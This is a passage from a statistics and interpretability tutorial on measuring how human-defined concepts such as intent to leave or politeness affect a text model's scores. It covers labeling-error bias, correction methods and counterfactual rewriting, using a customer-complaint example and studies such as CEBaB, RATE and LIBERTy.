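Pita proposes splitting a concept into parts, having the model quote evidence for each, and combining the answers by a stated rule. To measure the intent to leave, the model could answer three questions: does the writer mention ending the relationship, does this refer to the whole account, and is it a plan rather than a bargaining threat? The label would be 1 only if all three answers were yes. If the label were wrong, the company could see which answer caused the error.

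### Concepts without a true value

These checks assume that a right answer exists. Nakamura and colleagues argue that for some texts it doesn't, because careful readers can defend different interpretations. Their three students agreed no more than chance on whether political speeches used emotive rhetoric. Jacobs and Wallach call a concept essentially contested if people hold conflicting ideas of what it means, and give fairness as an example. A "complex" case could be one that involves many parties, is unusual or takes a long time to resolve. Even an intent may be unsettled, since a customer comparing prices may not have decided whether to leave.

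For many uses, stating which meaning applies is enough. If the company defines a complex case as one that needs staff from more than one department, the claim that the model gives complex cases higher scores is either true or false, and people who prefer another definition can still check it. A clearer definition also improves agreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one concept, with explicit rules for borderline cases, the students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

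A stated definition only supports conclusions about what it defines. COMPAS, a system that American courts use to assess defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. The definition is precise enough to test predictions of arrest, but it doesn't justify a court in reading the score as the risk of committing a crime. A more mechanical definition, such as a count of the word "cancel", can also measure something other than the intended concept.

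Some complaints will remain ambiguous under any useful definition. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range to account for these instead of forcing a label on each one. If 200 of 1,000 complaints clearly show an intent to leave and another 100 could be read either way, the share is between 20% and 30%.

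## How errors in a proxy distort an explanation

Once the company has an intent or complexity score for every complaint, it can compare those scores with its model's urgency scores. But annotators make mistakes, which carry over into the comparison. The simplest result is attenuation, which makes an effect look smaller than it is.

### Why effects shrink

Suppose staff answer 60% of polite complaints within a week, but only 30% of impolite ones that are otherwise similar. Politeness then raises the chance of a quick answer by 0.30. An annotator now labels the complaints. Of those labeled polite, 10% are actually impolite, and of those labeled impolite, 15% are actually polite. The chances of a quick answer for the two labels are

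$$\text{labeled polite: } 0.90 \times 0.60 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.57$$

$$\text{labeled impolite: } 0.15 \times 0.60 + 0.85 \times 0.30 = 0.345$$

The difference is 0.225, so a quarter of the effect has disappeared. Each group contains some complaints that belong in the other, which makes the groups look more alike.

Pryzant and colleagues, who separate the writer's intent from the reader's perception and the analyst's label, proved a general version of this result. The effect that an analyst estimates from the labels is

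$$\psi_{\text{proxy}} = \mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[\Delta(Z)\,(1 - \varepsilon_0(Z) - \varepsilon_1(Z))\bigr]$$

Z is everything else in the text that affects the outcome, and Δ(Z) is the effect of the perceived concept among texts with the same Z. A share ε₀ of the texts labeled as having the concept lack it, and a share ε₁ of those labeled as lacking it have it. In the example, these errors reduce the estimated effect from 0.30 to 0.30 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.15) = 0.225.

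The theorem has three main conditions:

- The text contains everything that affects both the reader's perception of the concept and the outcome, and the analyst compares texts with the same other content.
- The other content does not settle whether the concept is present, so there are texts with and without it to compare.
- Among texts with the same true concept and the same other content, the labeling errors are unrelated to the outcome.

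If readers also perceive the writer's intent correctly, the result applies to the effect of that intent. If the labels are more accurate than guessing and the concept never raises the outcome for some texts while lowering it for others, the estimate lies between zero and the true effect, so it has the right sign but may be too small.

The error rates in the formula are the shares of positive and negative labels that are wrong, which can be high even for an accurate annotator. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 complaints show an intent to leave, and the annotator judges 90% of each kind correctly. The annotator flags 90 of the 100 real cases and 90 of the other 900, so half of the positive labels are wrong. Of the 820 negative labels, 10 are wrong. Because the concept is rare, an annotator who is right 90% of the time reduces the measured effect to about 1 − 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49 of its true size.

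### Credit that moves to another concept

Explanations usually include several concepts, and an error in one can change the credit for another. Let A be the strength of a customer's intent to leave and B the length of the complaint. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6 because customers who want to leave write more. The model's output Y equals A, so the model ignores length.

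Software can measure length exactly. The annotator's score for intent is A* = A + e, where e is random noise with a variance of 1. The analyst fits a regression that predicts Y as aA* + bB. The best weights leave an error that is uncorrelated with both A* and B, which gives two equations:

$$a\,\text{Var}(A^*) + b\,\text{Cov}(A^*,B) = \text{Cov}(A^*,Y)$$

$$a\,\text{Cov}(A^*,B) + b\,\text{Var}(B) = \text{Cov}(B,Y)$$

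The noise adds 1 to the variance of A*, making it 2. It is unrelated to B and Y, so it leaves the covariances at 0.6 for A* with B, 1 for A* with Y, and 0.6 for B with Y. The equations become

$$2a + 0.6b = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6a + b = 0.6$$

The second equation gives b = 0.6 − 0.6a. Substituting this into the first gives 1.64a = 0.64, so a ≈ 0.39 and b ≈ 0.37. With exact scores for intent, the weights would be 1 and 0. Length gets nearly as much credit as intent because it helps predict the part of intent that the noisy scores miss. Exact Shapley values for this regression would be based on the same wrong weights.

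Labeling more complaints with the same annotator would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer. Averaging four annotators' scores would help if their errors were independent, because it would cut the noise variance to 0.25 and change the weights to 0.72 and 0.17. It would not remove errors that all four share.

This much noise is not unusual. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between two annotators' scores, and in some of the studies above, annotators agreed less than that on politeness and many political concepts. The bias also favors features that are easy to measure. Software records length, product and date without error, so an explanation that combines them with intent and complexity will tend to understate the importance of the two concepts the manager asked about.

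### When the sign reverses

Attenuation preserves the direction of an effect, but confounding can reverse it. Suppose the complaints model gives payment complaints 40 points more than delivery complaints and takes 10 points off any polite complaint. Impolite payment complaints score 70 and polite ones 60, while impolite delivery complaints score 30 and polite ones 20. The company uses the word "please" as a proxy for politeness. Customers with payment problems often write "please refund me" whatever their tone, so the word appears in 90% of polite and 70% of impolite payment complaints, but in only 30% and 10% of delivery complaints. With equal numbers of all four kinds, the average scores are:

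| Complaints | With "please" | Without "please" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 64.4 | 67.5 | −3.1 |
| Delivery | 22.5 | 25.6 | −3.1 |
| All | 56 | 34 | +22 |

Politeness lowers every score, but complaints containing "please" score 22 points higher overall than those without it because more of them are about payments. Comparing complaints on the same subject correctly shows a negative effect. The measured effect is still too small, as the theorem predicts, because 44% of one set of labels and 25% of the other are wrong within each subject. These errors leave 31% of the true 10-point effect, or about 3 points.

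Pryzant and colleagues also proved that without such an adjustment the bias can be of any size, even with an accurate proxy. They tested several adjustments on 17,000 Amazon reviews of music. The reviews were real, but the researchers simulated whether a customer clicked on the product, so they knew how much a positive review raised the chance of a click. They identified positive reviews with a list of positive words and, for comparison, with labels randomly corrupted to 93% accuracy. To adjust for the text, they trained a small language model to predict clicks from the label and the review, then compared its predictions when the label was set to positive and when it was not.

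The table shows the estimates in one of eight simulated settings and the average error across all eight, in percentage points.

| Labels | Adjusted for | Estimate (true effect 9.9) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Type of product | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 93% accurate | Type of product | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| Word list extended by a classifier | Type of product | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Word list | Text | 7.8 | 2.4 |
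| Word list extended by a classifier | Text | 9.4 | 0.4 |

Using better labels removed almost half of the error, as did adjusting for the text, and doing both removed most of it. In the four settings with strong confounding, the combined method slightly overestimated the effect, by at most 0.25 points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers then built a worst case, in which a positive review lowered the chance of a click by 15.0 points. The word list gave an estimated increase of 6.3 points. Extending the list with a classifier reduced the estimate to 4.2, and adjusting for the text as well reduced it to 0.5, with a standard error of 1.3. The adjustment removed the false increase but did not reveal the large decrease, so an analyst with only these data would have concluded that the tone of a review makes no difference.

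The researchers also varied the proxy's accuracy. Every estimate became unreliable when accuracy fell below about 80%, and simpler methods sometimes did better than the combined one when it was below 90%.

Pryzant and colleagues also studied 4,000 real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to see whether politeness makes a response within 15 days more likely. The estimated increase was 3.0 percentage points with no adjustment, 4.0 after adjusting for the product and company, and 10.3 with the combined method. Nobody knows the true effect, so these results show only how much the estimate depends on the method.

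Images raise the same problem. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) describes how irrelevant context in a picture can influence both its features and its concept labels, creating a spurious correlation between them. To correct for this, the paper's method first predicts the concepts from the picture's class, such as a bird's species, which filters out variation unrelated to the class.

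### Why explaining a model is harder

The theorem requires labeling errors to be unrelated to the outcome. That may be reasonable when the outcome is a staff member's response and the label comes from a word list, because the staff member probably won't make the same mistakes as the word list. But when the outcome is a model's score, the model and the annotator process the same text and may respond to the same misleading cues. For example, a complaint about a light switch can mislead both a classifier that looks for "switch" and a complaints model that has learned to rely on that word.

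This example uses the earlier error rates of 10% and 15% and assumes that the annotator finds an intent to leave in half of all complaints. The model normally scores complaints with this intent at 60 and others at 30. The table shows what happens when the model scores the mislabeled complaints differently.

| Model's scores for mislabeled complaints | Difference in score by true intent | Difference in score by label |
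|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 | 22.5 |
| The model makes the annotator's mistakes | 22.6 | 30 |
| The model gives 90 when the annotator misses an intent | 34.3 | 18 |

In the second row, the labels overstate the role of intent because the same complaints mislead both the annotator and the model. In the third row, the model responds most strongly to subtle hints that the annotator misses, so the labels understate the difference by almost half.

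*Large Language Models* (2024), which examines the use of such models in economic research, gives a formula that covers all three cases. If α* is the regression coefficient with the true concept and α the coefficient with the label, then

$$\alpha = \lambda\,\alpha^* + \kappa$$

Here λ is how much the true concept changes with the label, which is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 in every row. The term κ is the corresponding change in the part of the output that the true concept doesn't predict. It is 0 in the first row, 13.1 in the second and −7.7 in the third. The labels are equally accurate in every row, so the company cannot tell from accuracy alone whether its estimate is too high or too low.

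Adjusting for the text also becomes harder. Two employees may treat identical complaints differently, but a model with no randomness gives identical texts the same score, and a classifier gives them the same label. Comparing complaints with exactly the same text therefore can't show how the score varies with the concept. The analyst has to hold the other content fixed while the concept varies, even though the same words may express both.

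Labeling errors by language models can make an estimated effect too large or too small. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, reanalyzed 1,412 online complaints in China to see whether local officials hide accusations of wrongdoing from their superiors. With expert labels, the odds that a complaint was passed upward were 65% lower if it accused prefecture officials. With labels from three language models of similar accuracy, the estimated reduction ranged from 32% to 85%. *Large Language Models* reports a similar experiment with financial headlines, where changing the model or the prompt altered the size and sometimes the direction of the estimated relationship between good news and stock returns.

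This also makes manipulation possible. Baumann and colleagues, whose labeling experiments the previous section described, searched their 18 models and a few rephrased prompts for combinations that gave wrong answers. They could produce a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences. A company that wanted to show that a sensitive concept doesn't affect its model's decisions could probably find an annotator whose labels supported the claim.

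### Correcting for known error rates

If the company knows how often its annotator makes each kind of mistake, it can work backward from the labels. Suppose the annotator misses a share m of the complaints that have the concept and wrongly flags a share f of those that don't. If the true share with the concept is p, the annotator flags a share q:

$$q = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p) \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}$$

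In *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) apply this correction separately to each combination of the outcome and the confounding factor, then calculate the effect from the corrected shares. This allows the error rates to differ with the outcome, as shared cues would cause them to. But it requires estimating both error rates for each combination, so five bands of urgency and ten products would require 50 pairs of estimates.

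Small errors in those estimates can change the corrected share a lot. If the annotator flags 14% of the complaints in one group, and the company believes that m and f are both 10%, the corrected share is 0.04/0.80, or 5%. But if f is really 12%, the corrected share is 2.6%, and if f is 15%, the formula gives −1.3%, which is impossible.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues saw this instability in simulated data and in Yelp reviews, where they estimated how a positive rating affects whether readers mark a review as useful. The corrected estimates varied enormously, partly because the method sometimes divides by very small probabilities. On the simulated data, leaving the labels uncorrected worked better, probably because the classifier was nearly perfect. In the Amazon experiment, Pryzant and colleagues used a version of the correction with the exact error rates, and its average error was only 0.13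 points. The method works when the error rates are right, but a small sample may not estimate them well enough.

### Adding a hand-labeled sample

A more common approach is to have people label a random sample of the texts and measure the bias directly from it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest version of one such method, prediction-powered inference. To estimate how common a concept is, the analyst takes the share of texts that the machine labels as containing it and subtracts the machine's average error in the hand-labeled sample. If a language model finds an intent to leave in 26% of 10,000 complaints, and its rate in a sample of 400 is 6 percentage points higher than the rate from careful human labels, the corrected share is 20%. The result is correct on average whatever mistakes the model makes. Its precision depends on how much those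 mistakes vary, so better machine labels reduce the number of human labels needed.

Design-based supervised learning first trains a predictor of the human label from the machine label and other data. It then replaces each complaint's prediction g with

$$\tilde{y} = g + \frac{r}{\pi}\,(y - g)$$

where y is the human label, r is 1 if the complaint is in the hand-labeled sample and 0 otherwise, and π is its probability of being chosen. Suppose the prediction is 0.7, the true label is 1, and people label 5% of the complaints. The corrected value is 0.7 if the complaint is not in the sample and 0.7 + 0.3/0.05 = 6.7 if it is. Neither is a sensible label, but the average over repeated samples is 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 6.7 = 1, the true value.

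These formulas correct for errors in a concept that the analyst wants to predict. When the analyst is explaining a model, the concept is one of the variables that predict the model's output. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced design-based supervised learning, covers only the first case. Egami and Shin describe a version for the second case that corrects the averages used in the regression.

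In the example of intent and length, the regression uses the averages of A*², A*B and A*Y. A hand-labeled sample would show that A*² averages 2 when the square of the true intent averages 1, and that the other two averages are right. Replacing the 2 with 1 gives

$$a + 0.6b = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6a + b = 0.6$$

The solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so intent gets all the credit again. A real sample would give only approximate corrections. The method also works when the annotator and the model share mistakes, because the sample shows how the errors relate to the output without any assumption about their cause. But it requires a random sample with known sampling probabilities and correct human labels.

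### How well the corrections work

For the Chinese complaints, Egami and Shin used 500 expert labels, covering about a third of the data. With design-based supervised learning, they estimated a 72% reduction in the odds, compared with 65% when experts labeled everything. Over repeated samples, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the estimate from full expert labeling 98% of the time. Intervals from uncorrected labels contained it only 15% to 57% of the time, depending on the language model.

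A correction removes bias but increases random error, because it relies on a small sample. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) measured the combined error for three recent language models and three sets of texts, with the concept as the outcome of a regression. The table gives their results in percentage points for Qwen3-32B. They asked the model for the probability of each category instead of a single label.

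| Texts and human labels | No correction | Prediction-powered inference | Design-based supervised learning | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, 100 labeled by five people each | 16.8 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| Online comments, 300 labeled | 3.8 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Protest reports, 450 labeled | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

The uncorrected probabilities had the smallest error on two sets of texts and by far the largest on the third. A company would need some human labels to tell which kind of text it had. Design-based supervised learning was never the best of the four in this table, but with probabilities it beat human labels alone for every model and set of texts. A single label does not distinguish a complaint with a high probability from a borderline one. Using probabilities instead of single labels reduced the error of prediction-powered inference by 3% to 21%.

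Neither correction is consistently better than the other. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared them on four sets of texts. On average, design-based supervised learning made better use of the expert labels. But on news articles about misinformation, it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not find out why. They used at least 200 expert labels because both corrections became unstable with fewer.

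The benefit also shrinks as the number of human labels grows. *LUCID* (2026) reports that, in regressions about the steps of language models' reasoning, design-based supervised learning with 200 expert labels had less than a seventh of the error of using those labels alone. With about 1,200 expert labels, the two methods were equally accurate.

Baumann and colleagues are more skeptical of the corrections, which in their tests brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, about 10% of the tests for nonexistent differences gave false positives, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a correction. A small set of careful human labels may be the better choice for a company that mainly wants to avoid reporting a bias its model doesn't have.

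All these tests treat human labels as the truth, which is doubtful for concepts like intent. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) corrects the human labels before using them to correct the machine's. Two people label a random sample, an adjudicator settles a random part of it, and the same kind of formula uses the adjudicator's answers to correct the human labels. This deals with careless or inconsistent labeling, but it still requires an adjudicator whose answers can count as correct.

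*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found in a literature review that communication scholars largely ignored the bias that misclassification causes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several software packages that correct for it, including one for R that handles errors in explanatory variables as well as outcomes.

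### When nobody has the true labels

Egami and Shin propose using three or more imperfect annotators when the company cannot get labels it trusts. Three annotators who each answer yes or no can give eight patterns of answers. The shares of the patterns add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. The seven unknowns are how common the concept is and each annotator's rates of missed cases and false alarms. If the annotators' errors are independent, the analyst can solve for all seven.

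The analyst then rescales each label so that it is right on average. Suppose an annotator flags 80% of the complaints that have the concept and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. Each yes becomes (1 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 1.29, and each no becomes (0 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = −0.14. The rescaled labels then average 1 for complaints that have the concept and 0 for the others. Combining the rescaled labels of several annotators makes the result less sensitive to mistakes in the estimated error rates.

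In a simulation based on political advertisements, where the errors were independent by design, this method had almost no bias. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, compared with 2% for a majority vote of the same three annotators. On the Chinese complaints, where independence was not guaranteed, its intervals contained the expert result 86% of the time, which is below the intended 95% but much better than using the labels uncorrected.

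Independent errors are a strong assumption for language models. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, point out that such models share training texts and methods, and sometimes learn from one another's output. In the toxicity data they analyze, all three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic texts. If their errors were independent, the expected share would be 4.5%, the product of their individual miss rates. All three also wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the harmless texts, compared with an expected 0.3%. The models date from 2023, but the reasons for shared errors still apply.

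Egami and Shin relax the assumption by letting errors share causes that the analyst can observe, such as a text's length or difficulty. They also recommend using models from different companies, varied prompts, and human annotators who have not seen the machine labels. With four or more annotators, the analyst can check whether different subsets of them lead to the same answer. Disagreement would show that something is wrong, though agreement does not prove that the errors are independent.

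Chen and colleagues make no assumption about how errors are related and calculate a range instead of a single answer. With no information about accuracy, any share from 0% to 100% fits the labels. But suppose outside evidence shows that an annotator finds at least a share a of the real cases and correctly clears at least a share b of the others. If the annotator flags a share w of all texts, the true share θ must satisfy

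$$\frac{w + b - 1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{w}{a}$$

GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the texts in the toxicity data, with a = 0.795 and b = 0.871, so the true share had to lie between 49.7% and 70.7%. The experts put it at 65%. The range for the three models together was nearly twice as wide if the researchers kept only how many models flagged each text, not which ones. The same approach gives ranges for regression coefficients when the concept is an explanatory variable.

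A sensitivity analysis needs even less data. The analyst assumes several error rates and reports how the conclusion changes. Suppose complaints labeled as showing an intent to leave score 22.5 points higher and λ is 0.75. If the labeling errors are unrelated to the score, the difference by true intent is 30 points. It falls to 16.7 points if shared mistakes contribute 10 of the 22.5 points, and to zero if they contribute all 22.5.

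For the regression with intent and length, the analyst can vary the share of the variation in the intent scores that is noise:

| Assumed share of noise | Weight on intent | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Having a second annotator score the same items can indicate which row is closest. If the two annotators' errors are independent and equally large, a correlation of 0.75 between their scores means 25% noise, and a correlation of 0.5 means 50%. At 50% noise, the apparent effect of length comes entirely from errors in the intent scores.

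## Measuring a concept's effect by rewriting the input

In real complaints, intent, tone, length and subject vary together, so scores for one concept pick up the effects of others. A company can avoid much of this problem by experimenting on its own model. It takes one complaint, writes a counterfactual version in which the customer does not mean to leave, and compares the model's scores for the two versions.

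In the earlier politeness example, complaints containing "please" scored 22 points higher than the others, even though politeness lowered every score by 10. Rewriting an impolite payment complaint in polite language would lower its score from 70 to 60. That 10-point drop is the true effect of politeness, and it needs no adjustment for subject because both versions are about the same payment.

### The effect for one complaint and on average

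Let f(x) be the model's output for complaint x, c the current value of a concept C, and c′ the new value. Toker and colleagues define the individual causal concept effect as

$$\text{ICaCE}(x,\, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(C = c'),\ \mathcal{E} = \varepsilon\bigr] - f(x)$$

Here do(C = c′) means that someone sets the concept to c′ rather than selecting complaints that already have that value. The symbol ε stands for circumstances that the concept does not influence, such as who the customer is. The formula uses an expected value because the same customer could have written the new version in several ways. In practice, a researcher obtains one or more counterfactual versions and subtracts f(x) from their average score.

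The average causal concept effect compares two imaginary sets of complaints, one in which every complaint has the value c′ and one in which every complaint has the value c:

$$\text{CaCE}(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(C = c')\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(C = c)\bigr]$$

With equal numbers of payment and delivery complaints, the average score would be (60 + 20)/2 = 40 if all were polite and (70 + 30)/2 = 50 if none were. The average effect of politeness is therefore −10 points.

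### What should change along with the concept

A concept has causes and consequences. A billing error may make a customer want to leave, and a customer who wants to leave may write more sharply. Removing the intent to leave does not undo the billing error, so the error should stay in the text. Anything else, such as the customer's eleven years with the company, should also stay if it influences both the intent and the rest of the complaint.

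Whether the rewrite should also change the concept's consequences depends on the question. Suppose the intent to leave adds 30 points by itself and the sharper tone it causes adds another 8. The total effect is 38 points and the direct effect is 30. A manager who wants to know how the model would have treated a customer who planned to stay needs the total effect, so the rewrite should remove the intent and soften the tone. A developer who wants to know whether the model responds to the intent itself needs the direct effect, so the rewrite should remove the intent but keep the sharp tone.

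Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) show both kinds of edit in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, using a patient's message that describes a severe cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their example, a cough can cause a sore throat, and the same disease can cause both the cough and the loss of taste. For the direct effect, they told GPT-4 to make the cough milder and keep the other two symptoms fixed. For the total effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat. GPT-4 left the throat much as it was in one version and made it less sore in another.

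Either outcome could happen to a real patient. But averaging over such versions gives the right total effect only if GPT-4 produces each outcome as often as it occurs in reality, and Gat and colleagues acknowledge that it may not.

These choices require a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, and someone who knows the subject usually has to draw it. This may be hard for complaints, because anger can make customers want to leave, and deciding to leave can make them write more angrily. An editor removing the intention to leave from a complaint should keep the anger in the first case but may need to reduce it in the second.

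### Edits by people

The most direct way to get a counterfactual text is to have a person write it. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale by asking crowdworkers to edit real restaurant reviews. Each worker changed what a review conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise and kept everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" became "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". Workers could also remove a concept. Removing service from this review left "Excellent lobster and decor".

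The edits expanded 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Five other workers labeled the concepts in each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the concept had the intended value. The table compares how much, on average, changing a concept from negative to positive shifted people's ratings and the predictions of BERT, a small language model trained to predict those ratings.

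| Concept | Effect on people's ratings (stars) | Effect on BERT's predictions (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The model ranked the four concepts in the same order as people did, but it gave service and ambiance considerably more weight.

Human edits take a lot of labor. Many of the workers had to rewrite much of a review to reach their goal, which could also change other properties of the text. An edit is also only a worker's guess, since nobody knows what the same customer would have written after meeting a friendly waiter.

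### Edits by a language model and matching

A language model can make the same edits much faster. Gat and colleagues tell it which concept to change and which to keep fixed. They can also tell it which concepts may change as a result. When they use the edits to train another system, they filter out the failed ones with small classifiers.

Matching uses an existing text instead of a rewritten one. To estimate the effect of an intent to leave, the company looks for a complaint without that intent that resembles the original in every other relevant way, then compares the two scores. Some methods require both complaints to have the same labels for the other concepts, while others compare the numerical representations that a neural network computes for each text. Once those representations exist, searching them is up to 1,000 times faster than having a language model write an edit.

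Gat and colleagues trained a matching network to give each review a representation close to those of language-model edits that changed the right concept and far from those of edits that changed the wrong one. They used the human edits as the standard for judging every method. The classifier outputs a probability for each star rating, so each effect is a list of changes in those probabilities. Their error score averages three measures of the gap between the estimated and true lists: the difference in direction, the difference in overall size and the straight-line distance. For example, if the true changes in three probabilities are −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 and the estimates are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the error is about 0.10.

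The table shows average errors for five models that predict ratings, using either one counterfactual text or the average of ten.

| Source of the counterfactual | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the specially trained network | 0.52 | 0.46 |
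| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with a network trained to predict the rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Edits were far more accurate than matches, and averaging several texts helped every method. Matching was limited by the reviews available to choose from. When the researchers added the human edits to the candidates, the error of their specially trained network fell to 0.09.

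The complaints company would have the same difficulty finding matches. Five concepts with three values each allow 3^5 = 243 combinations, so 1,000 complaints would average only about four per combination, and many combinations would have none. Matching also needs a label for the concept in every candidate, which brings back the annotator's errors. Even so, matching on predicted labels is a strong baseline. When Abraham and colleagues compared it with six established ways of estimating concept effects, only two tied with it, each on a different measure, and none did clearly better overall.

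Gat and colleagues also proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals rank the effects of concepts correctly on average, provided the model's expected output is the same for approximate counterfactuals as for true ones. An actual editor may not meet that condition. A method that relies only on observed texts and outputs can get the order wrong, because a hidden common cause could change the true effects without changing the data.

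### When an edit changes more than the concept

It is hard to change one property of a text without changing others. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 Turbo rewrote users' prompts to change their politeness while preserving their meaning. The paper notes that the length of a prompt is likely to change as well. If the complaints model gives longer messages higher scores, adding "I would be grateful if you could" may raise the score because it makes the message longer.

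*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of error in reward models, which score language models' replies during training. The researchers tested whether beginning with a vowel affected a film review's score, which it should not. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review began. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as though an opening vowel lowered the score.

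Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o edits the new version back to its original value, and the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other. For a text x that has the concept, the estimate is

$$f\bigl(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(x, 0), 1)\bigr) - f\bigl(\text{Re}(x, 0)\bigr)$$

where Re(x, 0) is a rewrite that removes the concept and Re(·, 1) is one that puts it back. In the example, both rewrites had correct spelling and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. When the researchers increased the share of misspelled words, the estimates from one rewrite moved further from zero, but those from two rewrites stayed close to it.

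The correction works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the score by the same amount whether or not the concept is present. Typo corrections plausibly meet these conditions, but changes in tone may not. Suppose the complaint contains typos and scores 80, but would score 85 with correct spelling. As before, the intent is worth 30 points by itself and the sharp tone is worth 8.

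| What the rewriter changes besides the intent | Score without intent | Score with intent restored | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Corrects the spelling | 55 | 85 | 25 | 30 |
| Corrects the spelling and adapts the tone | 47 | 85 | 33 | 38 |

If the rewriter softens the tone when it removes the intent and sharpens it again when it restores the intent, the tone does not cancel out. The estimate from two rewrites is then 38 points, which is the total effect if the tone really is a consequence of the intent, but 8 points more than the direct effect. Length causes the same problem, because removing a plan to leave usually shortens the complaint and restoring the plan lengthens it again.

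The company can limit the change in length by replacing the sentence about leaving with a neutral one of the same length. Software can check the word count. Checking the tone requires another annotator, who may also make mistakes.

Double rewriting still removes much of the confounding. Reber and colleagues found that, for several widely used reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger when they simply compared texts with and without each property than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that these models' apparent preference for long replies may largely reflect other differences between long and short texts.

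One value of a concept can also be worded in many ways. "I am closing my account" and "I may look elsewhere" both express an intent to leave, but the model may score them differently. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that the concept then has no single effect. A researcher can define the change more narrowly, show that the effect is stable across wordings, or find conditions under which an average across wordings is meaningful. The paper also compares the measured effect with the effect of paraphrases that leave every concept unchanged. If such paraphrases typically move the urgency score by 6 points, a 5-point change after an edit to the intent is weak evidence that the intent matters.

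### A test with known causes

Human edits are a questionable standard for judging these methods because the edits are approximations too. LIBERTy, which Toker and colleagues released in January 2026, replaces them with texts generated from explicit causal models. The researchers decide which concepts influence which and write an equation for each concept, with a random noise term to account for differences between people. GPT-4o then turns the resulting values into a text, guided by a template and a short description of an invented author.

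To create the counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise terms, template and author the same, set one concept to a new value and recalculate everything that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again from the new values. They turn off the random choice of words because GPT-4o might otherwise tell a different story.

One of their examples is a short interview in which a human resources employee asks James, an African American nurse in a psychiatric department, for personal and demographic information. In this data set, the equation for the department is

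$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D)$$

with results limited to the range from 0 to 3. Here G is 1 for men and 0 for women, and R is a code for race, which is 0 for James. A department value of 2 means psychiatry and 1 means intensive care. If the noise term is 0.8, James's value is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. Changing only the gender gives 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1. The female version of James therefore works in intensive care, as in the published example.

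| Data set | Texts | What the models predict | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Posts about symptoms on a medical forum | The disease | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statements | The applicant's quality | 998 |

The texts average between 311 and 351 words, close to the length of the 400-word complaint, and each causal graph has at least eight concepts. Toker and colleagues explained the predictions of five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on the data, and gave GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 only instructions.

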